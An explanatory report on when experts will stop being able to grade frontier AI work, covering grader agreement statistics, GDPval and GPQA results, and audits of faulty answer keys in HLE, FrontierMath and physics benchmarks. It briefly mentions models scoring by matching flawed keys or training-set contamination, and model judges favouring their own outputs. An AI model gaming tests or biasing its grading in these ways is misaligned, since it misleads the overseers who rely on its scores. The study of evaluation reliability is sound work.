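# Forecasting when experts can no longer grade the work of frontier AI systems

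## What does it take to grade an AI system's work?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems with one another and with people. Usually someone writes the questions, someone supplies the right answers, and a person or a program marks the system's answers. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how mathematics benchmarks moved in about five years from grade-school arithmetic to competition problems, then to Olympiad problems, then to research-level questions that take experts days. Test-writers needed harder problems because the older tests reached saturation, the point at which the best models score so high that a test no longer separates them.

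Grading has also come to require rarer expertise, and only specialists can now grade the hardest work of frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time). The question of when specialists will lose this ability too is separate from the question of when models will outperform them. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is easy to grade, because anyone who knows the rules can see who won. People can also lose the ability to grade work that is no better than their own, if there is too much of it or if they cannot agree on what good work looks like.

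### Four ways of grading

The easiest way to mark a test is to match responses against a list of reference answers, which the marker can do with almost no knowledge of the subject. Writing the questions is harder. Contributors to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a collection of difficult questions with short answers such as a number, a polynomial or a formula, had to supply an answer that was unique, well defined and "unguessable", meaning that a reader with several guesses and no working should have no realistic chance of getting it right. The rules excluded proofs. The organisers accepted a question only if at most three of five models got it right, and a model was not supposed to fail through a trivial misreading, such as taking a variable called π for the number. So the writer has to know the answer, know that no other answer is defensible, and have some idea why models get the question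 wrong.

Much expert work, such as a proof or a legal memo, has no short answer to check, so a reader must judge the whole thing, usually with a rubric, a set of scoring levels with explicit criteria for each. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, and collected 39 proofs. Thirty specialists, three for each problem, refereed the proofs at a meeting at Harvard in June 2026. The editors hid each system's identity and assigned every proof to at least two referees, who rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. Seven of the ten problems received at least one proof in the top two levels.

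The errors the referees caught illustrate the skill that grading requires. Many of the proofs gave routine steps in detail but skipped the hardest one, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments", or cited papers that do not contain the result in question. A reader who did not know which step was hardest would probably have found the detail reassuring.

In a blind comparison, an expert sees two outputs without knowing which system made which, and picks the better one. This is easier than certifying either of them, but it yields only a ranking, and both outputs may be wrong. Biases unrelated to quality also affect the choice. People tend to favour the answer they read last and, to some extent, the longer one, according to Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*.

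A mechanical checker is a program that decides whether an output is correct. Huyen's example is code that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which is wrong if it returns anything but 5 for 15 and 20. Programmers check software with suites of such tests, and mathematicians can check proofs with Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Someone still has to specify what counts as correct, and it is easy to do this badly. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) studied when AI agents act on a user's behalf and when they stop to ask. In one part, a program accepted an action only if every detail matched the intended one, and 600 of 1,011 actions (59%) passed. Two reviewers who read a sample by hand put the share that did the intended thing at 94% and 96%. Most of the actions the program rejected differed from the intended ones only in formatting.

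The remaining option is to wait and see what happens. A bank can count the money that a fraud detector saves, and a shop can count purchases after it installs a recommendation system. Nobody has to follow the system's reasoning, but somebody has to choose the outcome that matters and establish that the system caused it. Purchases also rise when the shop runs a promotion, so Huyen advises a controlled comparison between customers who get the recommendations and those who do not.

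Developers often use a model judge, an AI model that grades the output of AI models, but people are still needed. NAAIMES, a network of government evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, recommends in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that evaluators check a model judge against human verdicts on a representative sample. That check is impossible if nobody can grade the sample. NAAIMES also warns that automating pulls evaluators toward whatever a machine can score, which may not be what they set out to measure.

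### What agreement between graders is worth

An obvious test of human grading is to have two people mark the same items. The agreement rate is the share of items on which they give the same verdict. It can flatter them badly. Two graders who each pass 95% of what they see, at random and without reading any of it, will agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

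κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two graders would agree if each gave verdicts at random in their own usual proportions. It equals the product of the two graders' shares for each verdict, summed over all verdicts. A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement.

The hand review in *DelegationBench* is a good case to work through. The two reviewers, both from the author's lab, worked separately and did not know which model had produced which action. As a secondary question, they labelled 200 actions as correct, incorrect or uncertain. They agreed on 191 of them, which is 95.5%, and yet kappa was only 0.173. The totals and the agreement rate together fix every cell of the table:

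| | Reviewer 2: correct | Reviewer 2: incorrect | Reviewer 2: uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1: correct | 191 | 6 | 0 | 197 |
| Reviewer 1: incorrect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewer 1: uncertain | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 192 | 8 | 0 | 200 |

Reviewer 1 called 98.5% of the actions correct and reviewer 2 called 96% correct, so by chance both would say "correct" at a rate of 0.985 × 0.96 = 0.9456. The other verdicts add nothing to chance agreement, because reviewer 1 never used "incorrect" and reviewer 2 never used "uncertain". The reviewers actually agreed on 95.5% of the actions, so kappa is (0.955 − 0.9456) / (1 − 0.9456) = 0.173.

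All 191 agreements concern actions that both reviewers thought were fine. On the nine actions where at least one of them saw a problem, they never gave the same verdict. Given how often each reviewer gave each verdict, they could only have agreed on between 189 and 192 actions, so the 95.5% carries almost no information about how well they grade. They differed on how to apply "correct" to an action that departed from the intended one, for instance by doing something safer. On the study's main question, whether an action did materially the same thing as the intended one, the same two people agreed on 97% of the 200 actions, with a kappa of 0.687. That is only three more agreements, but this time both reviewers had picked out the same six actions as failing to match.

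But kappa drops when nearly every item deserves the same verdict, even if the graders are good. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials. On one question the evaluators agreed 84.2% of the time, but kappa was 0.042. Zec and colleagues recommend using Gwet's AC1 instead, which estimates chance agreement differently and was 0.881 on the same data. That advice looks risky for grading AI systems. On the 200 actions above, AC1 is about 0.95, even though the reviewers never agreed that any action was faulty.

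This becomes more of a problem as models improve. If two graders each give the right verdict on 90% of outputs, good and bad alike, and make their mistakes independently, they agree 82% of the time no matter how many of the outputs are right. But kappa falls from 0.64 when half the outputs are right to 0.25 when 95% are, even though the graders are just as accurate. The share of each grader's rejections that are correct also falls, from 90% to about a third. Neither the agreement rate nor kappa can detect a mistake that both graders share.

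### Four conditions that can fail separately

Marro and colleagues use the term "post-comprehension regime" for a situation in which current benchmarking no longer measures significant improvement in frontier models. In that regime one or more of these conditions hold:

- People cannot reliably write questions at the frontier.
- People cannot verify reference answers, even if a model proposes one.
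- People cannot judge whole solutions.
- People cannot tell a hard question from an ambiguous or ill-posed one, so labels of difficulty stop meaning anything.

Marro and colleagues think the shift has begun, and they propose a protocol in which models criticise one another's answers and people judge only specific alleged errors. It seems too early to say that all four conditions hold, at least in mathematics. In June 2026 the First Proof referees could still read proofs of up to 12 pages and point out where they went wrong, though nobody measured how many errors the referees missed.

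The four need not arrive together, because they concern different kinds of work. Writing a frontier question requires finding a task that models fail. Abouzaid and colleagues tested their candidate problems on several models and dropped two, one because a model immediately reduced it to a known result and the other because a model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. Better models will eliminate more candidates this way, but their proofs may be as readable as ever.

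Checking an answer against a reference is also a different task from judging a whole solution. Every First Proof problem had a human proof of at most eight pages, which another expert had checked. On a problem about differential equations with random terms, one system found a correct proof by a different route, so the referees had to judge the new argument itself even though the reference proof was sound. For numerical answers, by contrast, an answer key is enough to mark a response even if nobody can follow its reasoning. In software, a test suite may spare people from judging whole solutions, but they still have to specify what the program should do.

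People could lose the ability to tell a hard question from an ambiguous one quite early. Marro and colleagues argue that telling them apart requires solving the problem, or nearly solving it. Once no one available can do that, a low score may mean either that the question is hard or that it is broken.

### The grading limit

A regime that begins when any one of four things goes wrong is hard to date, so a forecast needs a narrower target, the grading limit. This is the point at which available experts, working within stated limits on time and tools, can no longer tell right outputs from wrong ones at a stated accuracy. To date it, a forecaster must also specify the domain, the type of output, and who does the grading.

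In First Proof, two or three specialists in the field grade written proofs of at most 12 pages in research mathematics, with a budget of roughly a two-day meeting. Their accuracy is unknown because no one knows how many flawed proofs they passed. Marro and colleagues define a verifier by a fixed budget and allow "unresolved" as a verdict. Their human adjudicators could use any tool, including language models, and skip questions outside their competence. Graders with those freedoms should be able to keep grading AI systems' work for longer as the systems improve than graders without them.

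A forecast about grading accuracy should state both the share of wrong outputs that graders must catch and the share of right ones that they must pass. A single accuracy figure isn't enough, because if 95% of a model's outputs are right, a grader who passes everything is right 95% of the time but catches no errors. For example, a forecaster might predict that by the end of 2028, two specialists with 16 hours each and no AI assistance will catch fewer than 80% of the flawed proofs in a research-level set if they also have to pass 90% of the sound ones. These figures are only illustrative. Testing such a forecast requires outputs already known by other means to be right or wrong, such as proofs in which researchers have planted errors.

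Graders can reach their limit for different reasons. The most familiar is that they cannot detect an error even when they have time to look for it. This reason is the most closely tied to model capability, and better tools can postpone it.

Graders can also disagree because the standard is unclear. Pochampally asked three annotators what an assistant should do in 156 everyday situations, such as whether to delete a file or ask first. They were unanimous on 79 and had no majority on seven. These judgments don't require superhuman ability, and more time would probably not help much, but a clearer standard would. In a separate set of cases with explicit written rules, the right decision followed from the rules, so the study needed no human labels. A forecaster can't tell from a low kappa alone whether graders missed errors or lacked a clear standard. If the graders agree once one of them points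 out an error, the others had missed it, but if they all see the same facts and still differ, the problem is the standard.

Cost can also limit grading. Ten mathematics problems took up 30 specialists, and Huyen observes that people often turn to AI because experts are too expensive, too slow or out of reach. Here the experts could grade the work and would agree about it, but nobody can pay for enough of them. The date when grading becomes unaffordable depends on budgets and on how much output there is to grade, and more funding would delay it.

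## How often do expert graders disagree?

Some of the best measurements of how often experts disagree about one another's work come from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that rejects about three quarters of the papers it receives. In 2014 the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions, 166 papers, to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees reached different decisions on 26% of these papers, and that each committee rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports 23% disagreement and estimates that a rerun would change about half the list of accepted papers. Because most papers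 are rejected, much of the agreement is due to chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is roughly 0.26 for 2014 and 0.34 for 2021.

Those reviewers were judging their peers' work in a field they knew. So if experts disagree on a quarter of their verdicts about an AI system's output, that alone doesn't mean the work is too hard for them to understand.

### When every question has one right answer

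Experts often disagree on hard questions even when there is a single correct answer, which should make disagreement rarer. GPQA, which Rein, Hou and colleagues released in 2023, is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. One expert wrote each question, a second expert in the same field tried to answer it, and the writer could revise it once before a third expert tried it. The experts who tried the questions chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. Three skilled people from other fields also tried each question with access to the web, and they were right 34% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options.

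One of GPQA's creators, in a post on a site run by NYU, took the 65% agreement as a sign that up to about a third of the questions might contain mistakes. The team read all the validators' comments and found that in a quarter of the mismatches the validator had described making an error. Counting those as agreement raises the rate to 74%. The other 26% is a mixture of faulty questions and sound questions that a validator got wrong without realising it, and disagreement alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

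Agreement among experts doesn't prove that a question is sound either. One physics question in GPQA asked for the "Kraus operators" of a quantum state, although only processes acting on states have such operators. The question also had a wrong coefficient in one of its formulas. The second validator pointed out the bad wording, but only after the single round of revision had ended. A physicist who wrote in later said the intended answer could still be worked out from the question's other conditions.

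Most developers now report results on GPQA's "diamond" subset, which keeps a question only if both expert validators answered correctly, or if one did and the other made a demonstrable mistake. The creator put the share of diamond questions with an objectively correct answer between 74% and 100%, and guessed that it was near the top of that range. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a model released in September 2026, gives a diamond score of 96.0%. That fits the guess, but a model could also match a wrong answer key by anticipating the mistakes that question-writers make, or by having seen the questions in training. The expert agreement rate was supposed to mark the point beyond which scores on the unfiltered set stop measuring science alone, but scores can still rise past it.

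### When professionals compare finished work

Most professional work has no answer key. The largest attempt to grade it with human experts is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it includes the mostly digital occupations that earn the most in total. Professionals in those occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable that the professional produced. In one example, from a later conference poster, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a formatted procedure for handling reservations, with screenshots. Human reviewers checked each task at least three times, and five times on average.

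For the grading, Patwardhan and colleagues used a public subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. A different professional from the same occupation saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained the ranking in writing. Each model produced three deliverables per task and three people graded each one, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

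Patwardhan and colleagues report 70.8% agreement between two human graders. They scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and defined agreement as one minus the difference between two graders' scores. If one grader called a tie and the other picked a winner, that counted as half an agreement. If this happened in a fifth of comparisons, the graders would have given identical verdicts only about 61% of the time. The researchers don't report kappa, arguing that such statistics are less directly applicable to ordered scores. That seems a weak reason, since Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, has a version for ordered categories.

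Badly written tasks can explain only part of the disagreement, because graders rated 89% of the tasks as well specified. In a second exercise, the team took tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human professional and asked other experts how bad the model's work was. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought the model's deliverable was better. That is about what one would expect from 71% agreement. If 29% of pairs disagree, then in about 15% of all pairs the first grader rejects the model's work and the second prefers it. GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons, so a second grader would be expected to prefer its work in roughly a quarter of those losses.

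OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, which agreed with human graders 66% of the time. It was less reliable on outputs from OpenAI's stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own outputs.

The scores have risen quickly. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, won or tied 13.7% of its comparisons, according to Futurism's *PhD-Level Liar*. The best model in the original 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%, and the top model in the later poster scored roughly 74%. By April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* listed 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

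The measure then changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the July announcement of the next model, reports scores on a variant called GDPval-AA v2 as Elo ratings. These ratings summarise who tends to beat whom, so they rank models against one another instead of giving the share of comparisons in which a model matches a professional. Claude Fable 5 scored about 1,760, GPT-5.6 Sol 1,748 and GPT-5.5 1,494. Newer models don't always score higher. Artificial Analysis (2026), which maintains the variant, placed the newer GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. Patwardhan and colleagues had already noted that stronger models could replace the human baseline once it became too easy to beat.

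### What disagreement does to a score

If graders make mistakes, a model's measured win rate isn't its true one. A simple calculation shows how large the difference could be. Suppose that one of two deliverables really is better, that each grader identifies it with probability *a*, and that graders err independently. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

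Solving for *a* gives

a = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

With agreement at 0.71, *a* is about 0.82. (The equation has a second solution, 0.18. Two graders who are usually wrong agree just as often as two who are usually right, so agreement can never rule that out.)

Now let *t* be the share of comparisons in which the model's work really is better. The model gets credit when it deserves to win and the grader sees it, and also when it deserves to lose and the grader gets it wrong:

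measured win rate = t × a + (1 − t) × (1 − a)

Grading errors pull measured win rates towards 50%. If graders are right 82% of the time, a model that should win 90% of comparisons would have a measured win rate of 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18, or about 76%. Measured rates would range from 18% for a model that should lose every comparison to 82% for one that should win every comparison.

By the same reasoning, the automated grader trails humans by more in accuracy than the five points it trails them by in agreement. If humans are right 82% of the time and the automated grader agrees with them 66% of the time, its accuracy is about 74%, eight points below theirs.

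The current scores cast doubt on the assumptions behind all of this. GPT-5.5's 84.9% is above the supposed maximum of 82%, and GPT-4o's 13.7% is below the supposed minimum of 18%. The first discrepancy is small enough to be luck, since sampling error on 220 tasks could be a couple of points, but the second is harder to dismiss because it is 4.3 points.

The most doubtful assumption is that graders' error rate is constant. Graders can more easily pick the better of two deliverables when one is awful. GPT-4o could score as low as 13.7% only if graders were right at least 86% of the time, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed most on the weakest models. GPT-5.5's score is possible only if graders are right at least 85% of the time, which is plausible if its work is now often clearly better than the professional's. The graders may also have changed since 2025.

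The calculation also doesn't account for ties, whereas "wins or ties" counts every tie as a success for the model. A model would get a high score if professionals often couldn't distinguish its work from a colleague's, even if its work was no better. The public leaderboard also gives wins alone, as Epoch AI notes, and that figure is closer to what the calculation describes.

The graders' errors probably aren't independent either, and assuming that they are makes the accuracy estimate too high rather than too low. Graders share tastes and can be misled by the same polished formatting. Suppose a surface feature misleads both graders in one comparison out of ten, and they otherwise err independently. Then 71% agreement implies that each is right only 72% of the time, instead of the 82% implied by full independence.

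So the correction is a rough guide in the middle of the range and useless near the top. It turns the 74% on the poster into a true win rate of about 88%. But it turns Claude Opus 4.7's 80.3% into slightly more than 100% if *a* is 0.80, 97% if *a* is 0.82, and 93% if *a* is 0.85, and nobody knows *a* that precisely. A forecaster who extends the raw GDPval curve could also mistake scores leveling off near the graders' ceiling for a slowdown in the models.

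### When the majority defines the truth

In many fields nobody can look up which grader was right, so researchers treat the majority view of several experts as the correct answer. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the effect on scores. Suppose three of five doctors see a disease on a scan, which makes "disease" the official answer. Another doctor with the same training will presumably also say "disease" about three times in five, so their expected accuracy on scans like this one is 60%, however skilled they are. In general, an expert's expected accuracy equals the share of experts who support the majority answer. On 100 scans with three-to-two splits, the extra doctor has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80% or more. If nine in ten doctors support each answer, that chance is 99%.

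In the first case, the expert scores barely better than chance, so a test full of split decisions can't distinguish an expert from a novice. Having a third doctor settle disputes between two others doesn't solve this. As Elangovan and colleagues point out, the third doctor's verdict is one more opinion, and another doctor in that role might have ruled the other way.

They checked the argument on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Five radiologists labelled 500 of the images for various findings, and three other radiologists took the same test. The three scored 95% on average where the five had been unanimous and 63% where the five had split three to two, close to the predicted 60%.

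The comparison with AI models changes just as sharply between split and unanimous images. When the finding was a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, the radiologists were right 67% of the time and GPT-5.1 60% on the 50 images with split votes. On the 345 unanimous images, the radiologists scored 98% and GPT-5.1 72%. The split images make a weak model look nearly as good as a specialist. They can also rank models in the wrong order. Gemini 2.5 appeared to beat the newer Gemini 3 on split images but fell behind it on unanimous ones.

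Elangovan and colleagues' example of cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, is less convincing than some of their others. They report that a two-point gap between Gemini 3 and the radiologists widens to 35 points on the 162 images where the graders were unanimous. The gap is in F1, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of positive diagnoses that are correct. But only about six of those images showed the condition, so the F1 result depends on a handful of X-rays. The gap in plain accuracy was seven points.

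The cap also applies only to an expert who votes like a typical member of the panel. A system that had learned to predict what most radiologists would say could beat every individual radiologist, because it would match the majority more reliably than any one of them does. The paper therefore goes too far when it extends the 60% expectation to any classifier. For the same reason, a GDPval score above 82% isn't paradoxical if we don't assume that each task has a true winner. A score of 85%, for example, could mean that about 85% of professionals, averaged over the tasks, like the model's version at least as much as the human expert's.

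They advise reporting results separately for items with high and low expert agreement. GDPval could do this without new grading, because three people judged every deliverable. A win rate based only on unanimous comparisons would be more informative than the overall figure, but it would leave out the hard cases, which may matter most for estimating when experts can no longer grade AI work.

### Vague labels and written standards

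The lowest agreement figure comes from *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026), in which AI systems and simple templates generated questions about astronomy from papers published before a cutoff date. A judge then decided whether later papers had answered each question, partly addressed it, posed it without resolving it, or ignored it. Two human raters labelled the same 90 questions from abstracts. They gave the same label 41% to 44% of the time, depending on the aspect rated, and kappa was 0.17.

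This figure measures disagreement between a professional annotation team and the author, whom the paper describes as a non-expert, so it is not the rate at which experts disagree. The author was more willing to call a question answered, while the professionals' verdicts were closer to those of the stricter AI judges. Mao attributes most of the disagreement to the labels, which don't specify how much progress counts as "substantially" answering a question. The professional team's agreement with the main AI judge was no better on the 31 questions where the team felt surest than on the others.

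Five AI models labelled the same questions. Each model's kappa with the professional team was between 0.17 and 0.26, about the same as the other human's. Two of the newest models, from different companies, had a kappa of 0.60 with each other. Anyone who had validated the AI judge against a second AI model would have concluded that the labels were fairly reliable.

If vague labels are the trouble, better definitions should help. The most relevant evidence is from Forum AI, a company that builds automated judges from expert opinion. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, interviewed senior specialists about AI-written answers on news topics and turned their reasoning into written standards with examples. They revised the standards until outside experts could apply them consistently. Then two experts who had not helped to write the standards for citations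 labelled the sources in a fresh set of answers, and two experts also judged the answers' political neutrality. Goldfarb and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which reads on the same scale as kappa:

- type of source cited (scholarly, journalistic, commercial and so on): 0.83
- whether the answer was politically neutral: 0.72
- whether a source was state-controlled: 0.69
- which way a non-neutral answer leaned: 0.65

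These figures are much higher than 0.17, but the standards may not be the reason, because the company never had comparable experts label the same answers without them. Sorting a citation into "scholarly" or "journalistic" is also far easier than deciding whether astronomers have settled a question. Mao's raters had written guidance too, with ordered decision steps and worked examples, but it hadn't gone through the cycle of testing and revision. That cycle probably matters more than having a document at all, but a proper test would have two groups of experts label the same items, one with the finished standards and one without.

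Experts who follow the same flowchart will agree more often whether or not the flowchart is right, and Goldfarb and colleagues concede that another panel of equally qualified experts might have produced different labels. Agreement that comes from a shared flowchart could hide whether graders can still spot errors in a frontier model's work.

### Is disagreement rising?

Of the experiments here, researchers repeated only the NeurIPS one with nearly the same design. Disagreement fell slightly between the two runs, from 26% to 23%, while the number of submissions grew more than fivefold. This provides little evidence about AI, because the reviewers were grading human work, but it does show that a field can grow very fast without its experts agreeing less.

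Comparing benchmarks from different years is less helpful. Experts disagreed with GPQA's question writers on 35% of questions before filtering, and reviewers later disagreed with the answers to about 18% of the questions they checked in Humanity's Last Exam, a newer and broader benchmark. The two projects selected and checked their questions differently, so the drop probably has more to do with the selection than with the experts.

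Expert agreement varies much more between tasks than over time. In CheXpert, the same five radiologists assessed the same 500 images for each finding. They were unanimous about support devices on 69% of the images, about lung opacity on 54% and about an enlarged heart on 32%. A forecast for medicine as a whole would average over these differences.

GDPval graders agreed less about stronger models, which hints at a trend. At least part of the decline comes from changes in chance agreement, which is 76% for a model that wins or ties 13.7% of comparisons, 50% for one that wins half, and 74% for one at 84.9%. Raw agreement should therefore have fallen as models caught up with professionals and should now be rising again as models pull ahead, even if the graders' skill never changed. A higher agreement rate on GDPval in 2026 than in 2025 would not show that the graders had improved.

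This evidence does not yet show that experts disagree more about AI output than they used to. Testing that would require a study that gives comparable experts the same kind of task every year, corrects for chance agreement, and includes outputs with known faults. The existing figures are better used as baselines for particular tasks. The rows below are not a ranking because they use different measures.

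| Benchmark | Year | Graders | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS experiment | 2014 | Two independent committees | Accept or reject 166 papers | 74% (kappa about 0.26) |
| NeurIPS experiment | 2021 | Two independent committees | Accept or reject 882 papers | 77% (kappa about 0.34) |
| CheXpert | 2019 | Five radiologists | Three findings on 500 chest X-rays | Unanimous on 32% to 69% of images |
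| GPQA, unfiltered | 2023 | Expert validators against the question's writer | Multiple-choice science questions | 65% (74% after admitted slips) |
| GDPval | 2025 | Professionals in the same occupation | Choose the better deliverable | 71%, with half credit for some ties |
| Astronomy questions (Mao) | 2026 | A non-expert and a professional team | Decide what became of 90 research questions | 41% to 44% (kappa 0.17) |
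| AI answers on news (Goldfarb and colleagues) | 2026 | Two experts using written standards | Judge sources, neutrality and political lean | Alpha 0.65 to 0.83 |

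## How many expert-written answer keys are wrong?

When a model's answer doesn't match the answer key, the key may be wrong. Since 2025, several groups have audited well-known benchmarks by having experts sort a model's apparent errors into real mistakes, correct answers that the grader rejected, and faults in the question or its key. The auditors found faults in anything from an eighth of a benchmark's questions to more than half. Specialists had written most of these questions, and other specialists had often checked them before release.

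Some faulty questions have a wrong answer in the key, while others leave out an assumption, so that several answers are defensible but the key lists only one. A model can reason correctly on either kind and still be marked wrong.

### Questions kept because models failed them

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) from specialists in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. They kept a question only if leading models failed it. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for science, reported that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. The exam's creators had questions reviewed again, and the reviewers disagreed with the key on about 18% of them. As with GPQA's validators, a disagreement doesn't prove that the key is wrong.

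In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, reviewed the whole exam. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and worked solution, several models attempted each question eight times, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams then proposed repairs for the questions that looked fixable, and Alibaba's experts chose or combined these, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are labelled "uncertain" because the reviewers couldn't establish whether they were valid.

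Many of the 1,143 revisions fixed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scoring, so 1,143 is not the number of wrong keys. The share of questions with corrections that did affect scoring can be estimated from model scores, which Zhai and colleagues report for all the text-only questions and separately for those where they changed the question or the answer. The corrections raised GPT-5.2's score by 38.0 points on the changed questions and by 9.95 points overall. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up 9.95/38.0 of the total, or 26%. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the six other models in the comparison, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. So about a quarter of the text-only questions needed a correction that affected scoring, and some of the uncertain ones are presumably faulty too.

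One of the wrong keys concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model would accept a draft if both were the same model. The answer in the key was "less than always", because of tiny differences between computer chips' calculations. But the question was about the theory, in which the second model always accepts the draft.

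Reviewers could settle more answers in some fields than in others. Among the questions that failed the first check, they judged 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of the biology and medicine answers to be wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they labelled two thirds to three quarters of the answers uncertain. The difference probably reflects which specialists Alibaba had available, at least in physics, where a later audit with more physicists settled many more cases.

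### Errors that mathematicians missed

FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, had stricter checks than most benchmarks. Its problems take researchers hours or days to solve, and the answers are numbers or other mathematical objects that a program can check. According to *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), expert mathematicians checked each problem for correctness and ambiguity. Other mathematicians then reviewed a random sample and found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gave the original estimate as 7%, mentioned known uncorrected errors in 2% of problems, and used 10% as a cautious figure.

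The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two faults among the hardest problems in January 2026. A grading program had rejected correct answers from five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and a problem statement contained a mistake. Epoch AI also found a misprint in one of the public sample problems. Several models had correctly solved the problem as printed, so their answers didn't match the answer key.

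Then Epoch AI used AI to help review the whole benchmark. In May 2026 it reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags seemed valid. After human reviewers went through the flags, Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The changes affected 43% of the problems in the three easier tiers and 38% in the research-level tier.

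If 42% of the problems were faulty all along, the mathematicians who did the second reviews in 2024 caught about one fault in eight. This figure is rough, because the benchmark changed after its launch and the later review may have counted smaller faults, but only a very large adjustment would make the early reviews look reliable. The reviewers probably missed so many faults because checking a problem properly means solving it independently, which can take days. A reviewer who reads the author's solution instead is likely to accept its unstated assumptions.

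Epoch AI has said little about what the errors were. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls them "small but critical" and adds that scores rose across models while the ranking stayed similar. Without a breakdown by type, it's unclear how many of the 147 problems had a wrong key and how many had an ambiguous statement or a faulty grading program.

The low early estimate of faulty problems also distorted a forecast. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that models had collectively solved 57% of the problems in the three easier tiers, and guessed that unlimited attempts would raise this to at most 70%. After subtracting 10% for faulty problems, it concluded that about 20% were out of reach for the models of the time. But 43% of the problems in those tiers turned out to need correction or removal. If all those faults had blocked correct answers, models would already have solved practically every sound problem.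 Some faults were probably harmless, but unless most were, the true share out of reach must have been well below 20%.

Scores on the old version were just as easy to misread. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the easier tiers and 38% on the hardest, which seemed to leave a lot of room for improvement. On the corrected version, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% and 88%, respectively. Both the model and the test changed, so these scores don't show how much of the increase came from the corrections.

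### Separating the model's errors from the test's

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an audit led by physicists and computer scientists at Yale, went further by tracing each apparent error to its source. It examined text-only questions, each meant to have a definite final answer, from six physics benchmarks.

For four of the benchmarks, including the physics part of HLE, the audit covered only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. The model had up to five attempts at each question on two of these four and one attempt on the other two. Physics PhD students reviewed each of the 250 failed questions alongside the reference solution, the model's response and a preliminary AI-written review. For the remaining two benchmarks, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, a specialist in the relevant subfield reviewed each audited question, whether or not the model had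 failed it. CritPt's official solutions aren't public, so its reviewers derived their own.

The table gives the source of each error, and GPT-5.6 Sol's average score before and after the correction.

| Benchmark | Questions, before and after | Faulty question or key | Grader error | Model error | Score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5%, 90.2% |
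| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0%, 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0%, 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3%, 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0%, 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3%, 87.5% |
| Total | | 194 | 95 | 19 | |

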